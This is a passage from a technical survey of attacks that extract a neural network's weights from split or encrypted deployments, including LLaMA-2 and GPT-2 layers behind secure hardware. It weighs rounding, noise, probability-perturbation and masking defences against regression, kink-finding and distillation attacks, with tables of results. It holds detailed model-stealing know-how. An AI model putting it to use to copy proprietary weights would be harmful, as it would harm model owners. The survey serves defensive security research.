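The attack recovered the weights of some layers more accurately at 14 bits than at 18. Li and colleagues explain that lower precision makes the repeated inputs more varied, which makes the equations easier to solve.

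Going from 18 bits to 14 makes the rounding step 16 times as large, and with it the random differences between inputs, while the common vector stays the same. The ratio between the largest and smallest singular values therefore falls about 16-fold, so the computer's arithmetic errors obscure fewer useful directions. The rounding error on the outputs also grows 16-fold, but so does the signal, and the two roughly cancel. The only new drawback is that more entries are mismatched.

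A defender can't count on finer rounding to make weights harder to recover. Coarser rounding helps the attacker here because they have no other source of variety in their inputs. An owner who records ordinary text already has inputs that differ from one another by about as much as their own size, so rounding the outputs more coarsely only adds error.

#### What the attack could not recover

Some systems also keep the attention step private. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two sets of vectors, each made by its own weight matrix. A client that doesn't see those vectors can only solve for products of matrices. Li and colleagues recovered one such product, with differences under 0.004 in Pythia-70m and under 0.14 in GPT-2. They didn't recover the other because, treated as a linear layer, it would have 768² (about 590,000) inputs.

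They also suggest computing layer normalization under encryption. The client would then lack either the input or the output of every linear layer, so it would have no input-output pairs for recovering the weights. This hides values instead of distorting them, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the computation somewhat slower.

### How a few minutes of training repaired the copies

The recovered weights gave poor models at first. Perplexity on Wikipedia text shows the gap, and how much of it a short fine-tuning run removed:

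| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy from the attack | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after at most 6 minutes of fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, which training reduces. Fine-tuning closed 94% of the gap in loss for Pythia-70m and 99.8% for GPT-2.

The repair probably works because the errors are concentrated in certain directions of the activation space. One prompt explores few directions, so the regression estimates the weights accurately along those and poorly along the others. Ordinary text uses some of the poorly estimated directions, which explains why GPT-2's perplexity more than doubled. Training on ordinary text then corrects the errors in those directions, starting from weights that are already close to the originals.

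However, two controls would make the result stronger. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the original models in the same way, so if the training text resembled the test text, part of the improvement could be adaptation to Wikipedia instead of repair. They also did not train a model without stolen weights for the same six minutes. A model trained from scratch would almost certainly do far worse in that time, so a public model of similar size would be a fairer comparison.

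Less complete information about the weights helps much less. Kim and Lee trained copies of an image classifier from the original's output scores, with and without the column sizes that their attack had recovered. With 5,000 training images, the column sizes raised the copy's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%, compared with 82.9% for the original. Using column sizes from an independently trained model gave 74.0%, so the improvement came mostly from knowing roughly how large such columns tend to be, not from information specific to the stolen model.

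If an attacker can still recover weights close to the true ones, distorting the activations only adds a few minutes of training to the attack. The distortion is worth the lost accuracy only if a modest amount of training can't repair the copied weights.

### Attacks that see only the final output need much more precision

Attackers who can't see the activations can also recover weights, but only if the outputs are very precise. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. Along any straight line through a ReLU network's inputs, the output follows straight segments that meet at kinks, and each kink occurs where some unit switches on or off.

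A unit that computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 2 adds nothing to the slope of the output while it is off. Once on, it adds 6 to the slope along x₁ and 8 along x₂. An attacker who measures the slope on both sides of the kink, where the unit switches on, gets a difference of (6, 8), which is proportional to the hidden weights (3, 4). The position of the kink then gives the bias. The attacker groups the kinks that belong to the same unit, works out the signs, and uses the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*.

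The attack measures slopes by changing the input very slightly, so it depends on the last digits of the output. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course project, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja report that the relevant output differences are around 10⁻¹¹ or less. They rounded the outputs of three tiny networks and ran the published attack, which succeeded in eight of nine trials at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or below.

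The researchers then adapted the attack. A rounded output climbs in steps, and an attacker who knows the step size can estimate the slope by counting the steps over a long stretch. If the step is 0.001 and the output rises by 64 steps over a distance of 0.02, the slope is 64 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 3.2, accurate to about one step in 64, or 1.5%. The stretch must not contain a kink, where the slope changes. Coarser rounding requires longer stretches for the same accuracy, and eventually the network's linear pieces are too short.

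| Output bits | Average relative output error | Published attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The adapted attack succeeded in every trial at 20 bits and in five of six at 18, so the limit lies between 16 and 18 bits. More queries didn't change this limit. On a wider network, Noman and colleagues used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 47.8 million at 8 bits, but the copy's error rose from 12% to 74%.

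The researchers conclude that 8-bit outputs are safe, but one of their results casts doubt on this. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the copy's error was about 11% at 8 bits, no higher than at 32 bits. They counted any copy with an error below 50% as a success, which is generous to the attack. The largest network had only about 3,300 parameters, so the 8-bit threshold may not hold for larger models.

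Wu and colleagues note that attacks also exist for services that return only a label. The attacker can locate the inputs where the label changes to the full precision of the input. Rounding the output therefore can't stop extraction in general.

Kink-finding now works on more networks than it did in 2020, but precision still limits it. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that 64-bit arithmetic was enough to extract a full-sized CIFAR-10 classifier, but that much deeper networks may need more precision. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recovered at least eight layers, compared with about three in earlier attacks. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the method to GELU and other smooth activation functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. *ML Models Are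 Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out such attacks on its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

The owner of a split device is in a much better position to recover weights because they can run a regression on a linear layer. Regression averages over errors and doesn't depend on measuring small differences, so it still works when the outputs are single bits. Rounding to 16 bits defeats kink-finding but barely slows regression.

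#### A leak that fixed-point arithmetic creates

Low precision can also make a different attack possible. Cryptographic systems often store numbers as whole numbers in a fixed range, and a value that goes slightly past the top of the range wraps around to the bottom. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these jumps in place of kinks. Even if the network uses a smooth function such as GELU, the wraparound makes the output jump at a definite input. The attack recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded functions. Earlier attacks needed much higher precision and sometimes recovered only some of the parameters.

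Like a kink, a jump is useful to an attacker because its position gives an equation for the hidden weights. A jump is also much larger than a kink's change in slope, so it probably survives rounding that would hide the kink. Secure hardware that computes in ordinary floating-point numbers, or that clips large values instead of wrapping them, has no such jumps.

### Defences that add layers or reshape the weights

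In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020) proposed protecting a network from kink-finding by adding extra kinks. They inserted a small convolutional network between two layers and trained it to pass its input through almost unchanged while adding a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They removed the inserted network's biases or kept them close to zero so that it could not add the pattern as a constant. It therefore had to bend its outputs, which put new kinks among the original ones.

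On handwritten digits (MNIST), the loss in accuracy was small. LeNet, a standard network, fell from 98.78% to between 98.50% and 98.70%. A version with batch normalization started at 99.11% and scored between 96.64% and 99.24%.

Chabanne and colleagues tested their defense with adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to fool a classifier. They did not run an extraction attack. Between 12% and 39% of the examples that fooled the original network failed against the protected one, and up to 43% failed when the researchers inserted three small networks. This is weak evidence of protection because they increased each alteration in small steps and stopped as soon as it fooled the original network. Many examples therefore lay just past the decision boundary, where a slight change to the network could make them fail.

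The inserted network also gives no protection against a boundary attacker. The noise is fixed during training, so the finished network is deterministic and the attacker can copy the altered function like any other. Chabanne and colleagues mention inserting a different network for each query, which would behave more like fresh noise.

Defences should be tested against attackers who adapt, as a later defence shows. TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu published in 2025, trains units to have similar weights so that their kinks are hard to separate. Existing attacks did not succeed against it within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that the attack could still measure each kink, but its rule for grouping kinks merged units that agreed on only some of their weights. They replaced that rule with one that compares all the weights and the bias together, which raised recovery of the protected layer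 from 0% to 100% on six networks.

### The experiment that nobody has published

The most useful experiment for a defender would reduce the precision of a boundary activation step by step, from 8 bits to 1. At each step it would report both the accuracy of the defended model and the quality of the attacker's copy. No published study appears to have done this. The existing ones each cover a part:

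| Study | What the defender changed | Defended model | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Activations, 14 to 18 fractional bits | No accuracy by precision | Weight error, perplexity of the copy |
| Noman and colleagues | Final outputs, 64 to 4 bits | Output error | Output error of the copy |
| Kim and Lee | Noise on every layer output | Accuracy | Weight error, identification of the model |

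*Breaking TinyML* (2026) also comes close, because it reports the accuracy of both the target and the copy. The target, an 8-bit image model on a small device, scored 85.6%. Copies trained from 50,000 queries scored between 69.6% and 72.0% and agreed with the target on 79.4% to 82.1% of images. But the paper tests only one precision, and the attacker saw only final outputs.

Kim and Lee's experiment is the closest to the missing one, and its other results are no better for the defender than the ResNet-20 test. On ResNet-56, a deeper classifier, noise at 100 times the half-step limit left accuracy at 82.2%, while 1,000 times the limit cut it to 48.9%. In a finer sweep of nine noise levels on ResNet-56, none both stopped the attack and kept the model usable. On ResNet-50, with more detailed photographs, accuracy collapsed between 30 and 70 times the limit because noise built up over 53 layers.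 Of the noise types they tried, clipped Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the least. Averaging five repeats of each query cut the attacker's mean error at 1,000 times the limit from 0.92 to 0.38.

That sweep differs from a split model in ways that could favour either the attacker or the defender. Kim and Lee added noise after every convolutional layer, but a split model may have only one boundary, where the same noise would reduce accuracy less. Their attacker chose the inputs and recovered only the sorted columns of weights, but the owner of a split device sees the outputs in order and wants a working copy. Kim and Lee also did not let the defender retrain the later layers to tolerate the noise.

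Without a joint sweep, the case against coarse rounding depends on the least-squares formula and on accuracy measurements from unrelated experiments. The formula is exact only for Gaussian inputs, and real activations are not Gaussian. The sweep would not take long. At 2 bits, the calculation for a layer with 4,096 inputs gave about 141,000 pairs, which one desktop machine could record in less than five hours.

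## How well can a multi-layer block be copied from distorted activations?

When the shielded part has nonlinear functions between its layers, the attacker trains a substitute on the recorded input-output pairs instead of solving for the weights by least squares. Random noise at the boundary increases the number of pairs needed to find the best substitute, as does every extra hidden weight, but the noise does not change which substitute is best.

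### Why noise leaves the best copy unchanged

Work on distillation calls the substitute the student. Let g(x) be one entry of the hidden block's exact output, let y = g(x) + e be the value that the secure hardware releases, and let s(x) be the student's answer. The attacker adjusts the student's weights to make the average of (s(x) − y)² as small as possible. Expanding the square gives

(s(x) − y)² = (s(x) − g(x))² − 2(s(x) − g(x))e + e²

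If the noise e averages zero for every input, the middle term also averages zero, and the average of e² is the noise variance σ². Therefore

average of (s − y)² = average of (s − g)² + σ²

σ² does not depend on the student, so the student that fits the noisy outputs best also fits the exact outputs best. Suppose the true output for some input is 3 and the released value is 2 half the time and 4 the other half. A student that outputs 3 has an average squared error of 1. One that outputs 2.5 has an average squared error of (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, which is higher by 0.25, the square of its distance from 3. This holds for any student, including one too small to copy the block perfectly.

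Rounding does not meet the condition, because its error is the same every time for a given input. A student that does no rounding itself fits a smooth curve through the rounded values, and the errors on neighbouring inputs largely cancel when the rounding step is small. When the step is large, the attacker can use the range of true values that each rounded value allows, as for a linear layer, and count any student output within that range as a perfect fit.

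### More hidden weights need more pairs

With a limited number of pairs, the student partly fits the noise. Close to the right weights, a small change in any weight changes the outputs almost in proportion. The least-squares analysis then applies approximately, with every weight in the block as an unknown. Let p be the number of weights, k the number of output entries and n the number of pairs. Each pair supplies k equations, and for large n

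expected prediction error ≈ σ²p / (kn)

This is the error in one output entry. For a single linear layer with d inputs, p = dk and the formula becomes σ²d/n, so p/k corresponds to the input width. If this correspondence also holds for smaller samples, the student matches the defended model's own error after about 2p/k pairs.

The smallest LLaMA-2 model has layers 4,096 entries wide, each with about 202 million weights. At 8.44 tokens a second, the recording times are:

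| Hidden block | Weights | p/k | Time to match the defended model | Time to reach a hundredth of its error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 17 million | 4,096 | 16 minutes | 14 hours |
| Feed-forward step of one layer | 135 million | 33,024 | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |
| One complete layer | 202 million | 49,408 | 3.3 hours | 6.8 days |
| Four complete layers | 810 million | 197,632 | 13 hours | 27 days |

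The time an attacker needs to match the defended model does not depend on the noise level σ. Hiding more layers increases that time, and it slows the model instead of reducing its accuracy. In a block with attention, each output also depends on earlier tokens, so the attacker has to save whole sequences in order, but every token still provides an input-output pair.

These times are lower limits because the formula assumes that training has already brought the student close to the right weights. A student that starts from random weights may settle on a poor solution, and the risk probably grows with the number of hidden layers. This difficulty comes from the block's depth and would exist without any distortion.

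### An attention head behind encryption

*Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, by Folkerts and Tsoutsos, describes an attack on a nonlinear block of a language model using inexact outputs. The paper studies ConcreteML, a library for computing on encrypted data. In ConcreteML's GPT-2 example, the server keeps a single attention head, one of several parallel units that compare tokens within a layer. The user runs the rest of the model and sees the head's inputs and outputs. The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the library rounds all values to a fixed grid, which introduces error into the outputs.

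The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sent inputs made of random whole numbers between −63 and 32, each input being eight tokens of 768 entries, and recorded outputs of eight tokens by 64 entries.
2. They set up an attention head of the same shape with three unknown weight matrices.
3. They trained it to minimize the squared error against the recorded outputs, using 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 queries.
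4. They measured the error on 1,000 further queries.

The error was 0.0020 with 1,000 queries and 0.0018 with more. Folkerts and Tsoutsos attribute the remaining 0.0018 to the conversion to whole numbers.

These numbers roughly agree with the formula. The head has 147,456 weights and 64 output entries per token, so p/k is 2,304, and 1,000 queries of eight tokens give 8,000 pairs. If the rounding error acts like noise with a variance of 0.0018, the formula predicts an extra error of about 0.0005, compared with the measured 0.0002.

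The 0.0018 is the gap between the copy's answers and the server's rounded answers. A perfect copy of the unrounded head would show about the same gap, so the copy's answers may be closer to the original head's than the server's are.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos report the output error but not the typical size of the outputs, so it is hard to tell how small an error of 0.0018 is. They conclude that the copy converged to the correct weights but do not compare its weights with the originals. They tested only one level of rounding and used random whole numbers, which differ from the activations that real text produces.

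They suggest that a malicious user could hide the 1,000 queries in one prompt, because ChatGPT-style models accept prompts of 4,096 tokens. But each query has eight tokens, so the attack needs 8,000 tokens, which is still only two prompts.

As a remedy, they propose encrypting more of the model, including several layers in a row. A complete GPT-2 layer has 48 times as many weights as the single head, but the number of weights per output, p/k, rises only fourfold, from 2,304 to 9,216, because the layer returns 768 numbers per token instead of 64. Stacking layers would help more than widening the hidden part, because it adds weights without adding outputs.

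### How good a copy the attacker can make without the boundary

Even a boundary that revealed nothing would leave the attacker the black-box floor, the best copy from final answers alone. Zhang and colleagues measured it for several image classifiers. Their attacker started from a public model of the same design, sent fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set, and received only labels. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized classifier, the copies reached these accuracies:

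| Images | Whole model open | Last layer shielded | First four layers shielded | 20% of layers shielded | Whole model shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | 95.91% | 87.55% | 93.94% | 92.61% | 19.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 70.11% | 78.01% | 79.28% | 15.41% |
| STL10 (ten categories) | 87.45% | 86.03% | 85.05% | 80.83% | 21.66% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 90.78% | 85.65% | 84.65% | 76.43% | 45.41% |

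The last column is the floor for the attacker's accuracy, and the three columns before it show the attacker's accuracy against split designs, which leave some layers exposed. In those designs the attacker copied the open layers' weights, filled the gaps from the public model and trained on labels, without using any boundary activations. Distorting those activations therefore cannot make the copies worse. On CIFAR-10, a perfect boundary defence for a design that shields only the last layer would still leave the attacker with 87.55% accuracy, compared with the floor of 19.88%, because developers train the open layers on private data along with the rest.

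Zhang and colleagues' TEESlice avoids this by building the open part from public weights and training only small secret slices. Copies of its ResNet-18 reached 31.40% on CIFAR-10 and 10.90% on CIFAR-100, both close to the floor.

The black-box floor depends on what the attacker has. An attacker with fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has fewer than 500 labels. A device owner can send far more queries and, if the late layers run on the open processor, can also read the score of every possible answer, not just the top label. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, tested an attacker who received all the probabilities. The original classifier scored 95.33% on CIFAR-10. Copies reached 85.17% when the attacker's images came from a different data set, and 91.78% when the attacker sent images chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. The floor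 for this one task therefore lies between about 20% and 92%.

Public models raise the minimum accuracy an attacker can reach because they supply most of the knowledge before the first query. *StolenEncoder* (2022), a study of attacks on models that turn images into vectors, gives an idea of the size of this effect. It compares copies with a model that the attacker trained without querying the original, on a set of images 3% as large as the original's training set. On a traffic-sign task, the attacker's own model scored 66.42%, a copy made with 1,500 queries scored 77.73%, and the original scored 80.67%. With a 5% set, the attacker's own model reached 71.40%. Most of the copy's accuracy thus came from the attacker's images rather than the queries.

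Developers often fine-tune a public language model instead of training one from scratch. The attacker can then download the public version of the shielded layers and use its weights to initialize the student. This gives the attacker a working model before recording any activations. It also makes training less likely to stall, because the student starts near the fine-tuned weights.

### Defences that distort feature vectors

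Companies sell access to encoders, models that turn an image or text into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Customers train their own small classifiers on these vectors. This setup is the closest published parallel to a split model, with the feature vector as the boundary activation and the customer's classifier as the late layers. An attacker queries the encoder and trains a student model to reproduce its vectors.

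An encoder can be copied more accurately from its vectors than from labels. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022), the original encoder supported 79.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A copy trained on its vectors reached 75.5%, and one trained on labels reached 66.9%.

Three groups have measured how distorting the vectors affects an honest customer and a copy. *StolenEncoder* used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on traffic signs. The other two groups tested on CIFAR-10. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) compared constant noise with a defence that reacts to each customer's behaviour. All figures are accuracy in percent, first without the defence and then with it.

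| Distortion of the vector | Source | Honest customer | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to one decimal place | *StolenEncoder* | 80.67 → 72.87 | 79.43 → 77.05 |
| Keeping the 50 largest of 512 entries | *StolenEncoder* | 80.67 → 72.57 | 79.43 → 74.48 |
| Crafted change of up to 0.05 per entry | *StolenEncoder* | 80.67 → 70.75 | 79.43 → 56.52 |
| Noise, mean 0, standard deviation 4 | Dziedzic and colleagues | 66.7 → 63.1 | 66.3 → 63.4 |
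| Noise, mean 10, standard deviation 4 | Dziedzic and colleagues | 67.1 → 62.2 | 66.3 → 55.8 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Dubiński and colleagues | 90.41 → 90.20 | 65.2 → 64.92 |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | Dubiński and colleagues | 90.41 → 65.11 | 65.2 → 36.32 |
| B4B (noise grows with use) | Dubiński and colleagues | 90.41 → 90.24 | 65.2 → 35.72 |

#### Rounding and plain noise

Rounding to one decimal place hurt the honest customer more than the thief. On two other encoders, it cut the customer's accuracy from 74.97% to 66.25% and from 79.69% to 70.13%, while the copies' accuracy rose by half a point. The theory predicts this because the customer always receives a rounded vector, while the student averages over thousands of rounded vectors and then produces unrounded ones.

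Zero-mean noise lowered both the customer's and the attacker's scores by about three points. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the customer scored higher with noise of standard deviation 2 (67.2%) than with no noise (66.7%). The copy was more accurate than the formula suggests, because Dziedzic and colleagues used 9,000 queries, while p/k for a network of this kind with 512 outputs is at least about 22,000. Gradient training probably learns the broad shape of a function before it fits noise, which would help an attacker who has few pairs.

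Noise with a mean of 10 was a better defence in this test, but the attacker did not adapt. The copy lost about ten points and the customer five. With a standard deviation of 1, the copy lost nine points and the customer only one or two. The student had to learn a large constant shift in every entry, which an attacker can remove by subtracting the average of all the returned vectors before training. The subtraction also removes the true average, but this does not matter because the later classifier has its own constant term.

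#### Changes aimed at the student

Among the distortions that everyone received, the crafted change in the third row produced the widest gap between the copy's loss (23 points) and the customer's (10 points). The service trains its own student, works out which small change to each vector would raise that student's error most, and adds it. These changes depend systematically on the input, so they don't average out the way random noise does.

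That result depends on favourable conditions, including a defender who knew the attacker's exact training settings. The gap between the customer's loss and the copy's loss was much smaller for the other two encoders. With the same limit of 0.05 on the change to each entry, the customer lost 15 points on each encoder, and the copies lost 18 and 20. When the experimenters limited the total length of the change instead, the customer lost more than the attacker did on one encoder.

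#### Noise for suspicious customers only

B4B is the only defence in the table that made the copy much worse while barely affecting the customer. It divides the space of possible vectors into 4,096 buckets and counts how many of them each customer's vectors have reached. Someone with one task, such as reading house numbers, stays in a small region. In the tests, 50,000 queries for an ordinary task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%. B4B adds noise that starts near zero and grows exponentially with the share of filled buckets, so extra queries make the copy worse. With 100,000 queries, the copy scored 12.01%, compared with 68.1% without a defence.

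An attacker could open several accounts and use each for a small region. B4B therefore transforms each customer's vectors differently, for example by shuffling their entries, so the attacker has to learn how to convert one account's vectors into another's. Copies made from two accounts scored 39.56%, and copies made from six scored 26.62%.

The noise levels are hard to interpret on their own. Dubiński and colleagues report that a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces all four of their tasks to guessing, which is inconsistent with the table's 65.11% for a standard deviation of 10. The comparison between customer and copy does not depend on how the noise is scaled.

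Dziedzic and colleagues had tried a simpler selective defence, which replaces a vector with noise when it closely resembles an earlier one. It cut a copy's accuracy from 53.1% to 41.2% and the honest customer's from 66.9% to 65.4%. It works only against attackers who send several versions of each image, and the attacker who sent each image once had reached 66.3% accuracy.

### Defences that distort class probabilities

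Other defences protect classifiers that return a probability for each possible label. They rely on the service being able to change these probabilities a great deal without changing the top label.

According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), ModelGuard chooses perturbations that minimize the information an attacker can recover from the outputs, subject to a limit on the loss of usefulness, and aims to hold up against attackers who adapt. *JudgeStealer* also notes that few defences for language models rely on output perturbation alone.

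EMMA, a method by Wu, Fu and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities by a fixed table. With ten labels, the table has ten rows and ten columns, and each row spreads one label's probability over all ten. The largest number in each row stays on that row's own label, so the top answer usually survives. The developers choose the other numbers by alternately training a simulated thief and adjusting the table so that the thief learns as badly as possible.

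*DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) trains a low-precision classifier for phones and similar devices. It starts from ordinary training with rounding applied and adds a reward for probabilities that differ from those of the full-precision original. The training still penalizes wrong labels, and a constant sets the balance between this penalty and the reward.

The table gives accuracy in percent. EMMA's developers allowed the honest user to lose 2 points of accuracy. For DivQAT, the figures before the arrow come from a classifier that had ordinary low-precision training.

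| Defence and task | Attacker's images | Honest user | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 95.33 → about 93.3 | 85.17 → 52.91 |
| EMMA, CIFAR-10 | Similar | 95.33 → about 93.3 | 91.78 → 80.60 |
| DivQAT, CIFAR-10 | Related | 84.48 → 79.97 | 79.60 → 76.48 |
| DivQAT, CIFAR-100 | Related | 63.67 → 57.62 | 41.48 → 34.71 |
| DivQAT, house numbers | Unrelated | 94.22 → 90.72 | 90.78 → 79.03 |
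| DivQAT, traffic signs | Unrelated | 92.77 → 93.12 | 49.82 → 47.97 |

EMMA did well against an attacker with unrelated images but much less well against one with similar images. The second attacker resembles a device owner, who can record the model in normal use. Perturbing the probabilities at random, with the same 2-point allowance, left copies at 77.21% and 88.18% in the two cases, so choosing the table carefully helped.

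The attacker in EMMA did not adapt to the defence, however. An attacker could ignore the probabilities and train on the top label, which is still correct nearly as often as before. They could also work out the table from the returned probabilities, which are almost exactly one row of the table when the classifier is confident. The outputs for confidently classified images therefore form ten clusters, and the centre of each gives a row. If the table has an inverse, the attacker can then recover the original probabilities.

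On house numbers, DivQAT lowered the copy's accuracy by 12 points and the honest user's by 3.5, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the copy's by only 3.1 points and the honest user's by 4.5. DivQAT was much more effective against attacks that generate their own query images. In one, the copy's accuracy on house numbers fell from 93% to 16%. These attacks need about 20 million queries and use the classifier's answers to guide their search, so distorted answers disrupt them more. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that DivQAT may not work when the attacker uses only labels.

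### Detecting and undoing the distortion

An attacker who suspects a distortion can try to remove it before training the student. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for feature vectors. The attacker trains 128 encoders on public images and applies the known defences to them, which gives pairs of clean and distorted vectors. For each defence, a small classifier learns to recognize the traces that defence leaves. These classifiers were right more than 98% of the time on simple image sets. Some traces are obvious, since rounded values have few digits and a vector cut to its largest entries is mostly zeros. Another network then learns to turn distorted vectors back into clean ones.

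The second step is possible because the entries of a feature vector depend on one another, so the network can infer part of a lost value from the rest. With an existing attack on CIFAR-10, the cleaning step raised the copy's accuracy in every case:

| Distortion | Copy without cleaning | Copy with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 64.57% | 77.23% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | 62.33% | 78.59% |
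| Largest entries only | 63.55% | 76.12% |

Cleaning also helped when the attacker had not anticipated the defence. A cleaning network trained on noise and zeroed entries, but not on rounding, raised the copy's accuracy under rounding from 59.33% to 71.62%. Training the cleaning network for CIFAR-10 took just under six hours, and the attacker can reuse it against other encoders. The gains were smaller on ImageNette, a set of more detailed photographs, where the copy's accuracy under rounding rose from 67.21% to 72.13% with the same attack.

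These results don't include the accuracy of an honest customer or of a copy of the undefended encoder, so they don't show how much of the damage the cleaning repaired. The customer's loss matters a great deal in such comparisons. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment from *StolenEncoder* in which perturbation reduced a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The same perturbation reduced the honest customer's accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%.

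An attacker can also remove noise by averaging over repeated queries. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the number of repetitions needed to recover the clean scores for one input, and chooses the noise level to set that number. The limit does not apply to an attacker who trains a student on many different inputs, because training averages the noise across them and the attacker never needs the clean scores for any particular input.

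### Why these defences do not carry over to a split model

EMMA and DivQAT rely on the fact that a classifier's other probabilities can change a great deal without changing its top label. A boundary activation has no top label, and the late layers use the whole vector, so an error in any entry can affect the answer. In the accuracy measurements for distorted boundaries, accuracy falls steeply below about 6 bits.

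As with a linear layer, large student errors in directions that the late layers ignore give no protection, because the attacker attaches the student to those same layers. Since the late layers' weights are exposed, the attacker can also train the student through them and compare final scores instead of boundary vectors, which concentrates training on the errors that affect the answer.

Selective defences fail for a different reason. B4B gives good vectors to customers with a narrow task and bad ones to customers who explore widely, which only works if honest customers and attackers are different people. The owner of a split device is both the customer and the attacker, and any vector good enough to give the owner a correct answer is also a good training example. The transformations that B4B applies to each account do not help either, because one device supplies all the pairs an attacker needs,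 so the attacker does not have to combine data from several accounts.

An attacker who owns a split device also has a smaller job than one who queries an online encoder and has to reproduce the whole network from its inputs and outputs. The owner knows the design of the hidden block, sees the exact vector that enters it and already has every other layer. If the first copy is imperfect, the owner can fine-tune the assembled model, as Li and colleagues did with the GPT-2 weights they recovered.

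The secure hardware could still count tokens and, after a set number, refuse to answer or add heavy noise. An attacker was estimated to need about 99,000 tokens to make a copy of one complete LLaMA-2 layer that is as accurate as the defended model. A customer who generates 2,000 tokens a day would reach that number in about seven weeks, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would also cut off ordinary customers.

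## Do masks that the secure hardware removes avoid the accuracy cost?

Distortion reduces accuracy because it stays in the values that the open layers use. The secure hardware cancels a removable mask exactly, so the model's answer stays the same. Masking requires extra computation inside the secure hardware and extra traffic across the boundary, and most designs that reduce this overhead have turned out to leak the weights.

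### Masking one multiplication

Suppose the open processor has to multiply an input x by a weight table W without seeing x. The secure hardware picks a random vector m and sends x + m. The open processor returns W(x + m), which equals Wx + Wm. The secure hardware subtracts Wm and keeps Wx.

The example layer with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) turns the input (1, 2) into (4, 5). Here is the same calculation with a mask, keeping only remainders after division by 101:

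1. The secure hardware picks m = (57, 80) and sends x + m = (58, 82).
2. The open processor computes 2·58 + 82 = 198, which leaves 97, and −58 + 3·82 = 188, which leaves 87. It returns (97, 87).
3. The secure hardware computes Wm in the same way and gets (93, 82).
4. It subtracts (93, 82) from (97, 87) and gets (4, 5), the exact output.

If each entry of m is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, then each entry of x + m is too, whatever x is. The owner would see 58 just as often if the true entry were 40 instead of 1. Repeating the prompt doesn't help the owner, because the average of x + m is the same for every x.

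Ordinary decimal numbers don't allow this. A mask has to come from a limited range, and masked values near the ends of the range reveal information about x. If m lies between 0 and 100, a masked value of 0.2 means that x is at most 0.2. A mask a million times as large as the activations would hide them better, but at 32-bit precision only about one digit of the activation would remain after the mask is subtracted.

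Exact masking therefore needs whole numbers and a remainder step, so the system must first round weights and activations to a fixed grid. The modulus must be large enough that true results never wrap around. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* uses 2³¹ − 1, which leaves room for results up to about 1.07 billion in either direction. The matrix it masks in Meta's LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 inputs. With 8-bit weights and 10-bit activations, the largest possible sum is about 930 million, so it always fits. Rounding this finely reduces accuracy very little. The paper reports that the masked model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the unprotected one.

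### What the mask hides

The mask hides x and Wx but not W, because the open processor needs W to do the multiplication. A mask therefore protects weights only when combined with another measure. SLIP, for example, keeps only a small secret part of each weight matrix in the secure hardware, and the mask prevents the owner from seeing the input-output pairs that would expose that part.

Activations outside the secure hardware also have to stay masked for the rest of the computation. The open processor can't apply a nonlinear function to a masked value, because the function of x + m doesn't separate into a part for x and a part for m. So at every nonlinear step, the secure hardware has to remove the mask, apply the function and add a new mask. If it releases a true activation to open late layers, the owner again has pairs of x and y for everything before that point, and the regression and distillation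 attacks work as before. A split with unmodified open late layers therefore can't use removable masks.

### Why a fixed set of masks fails

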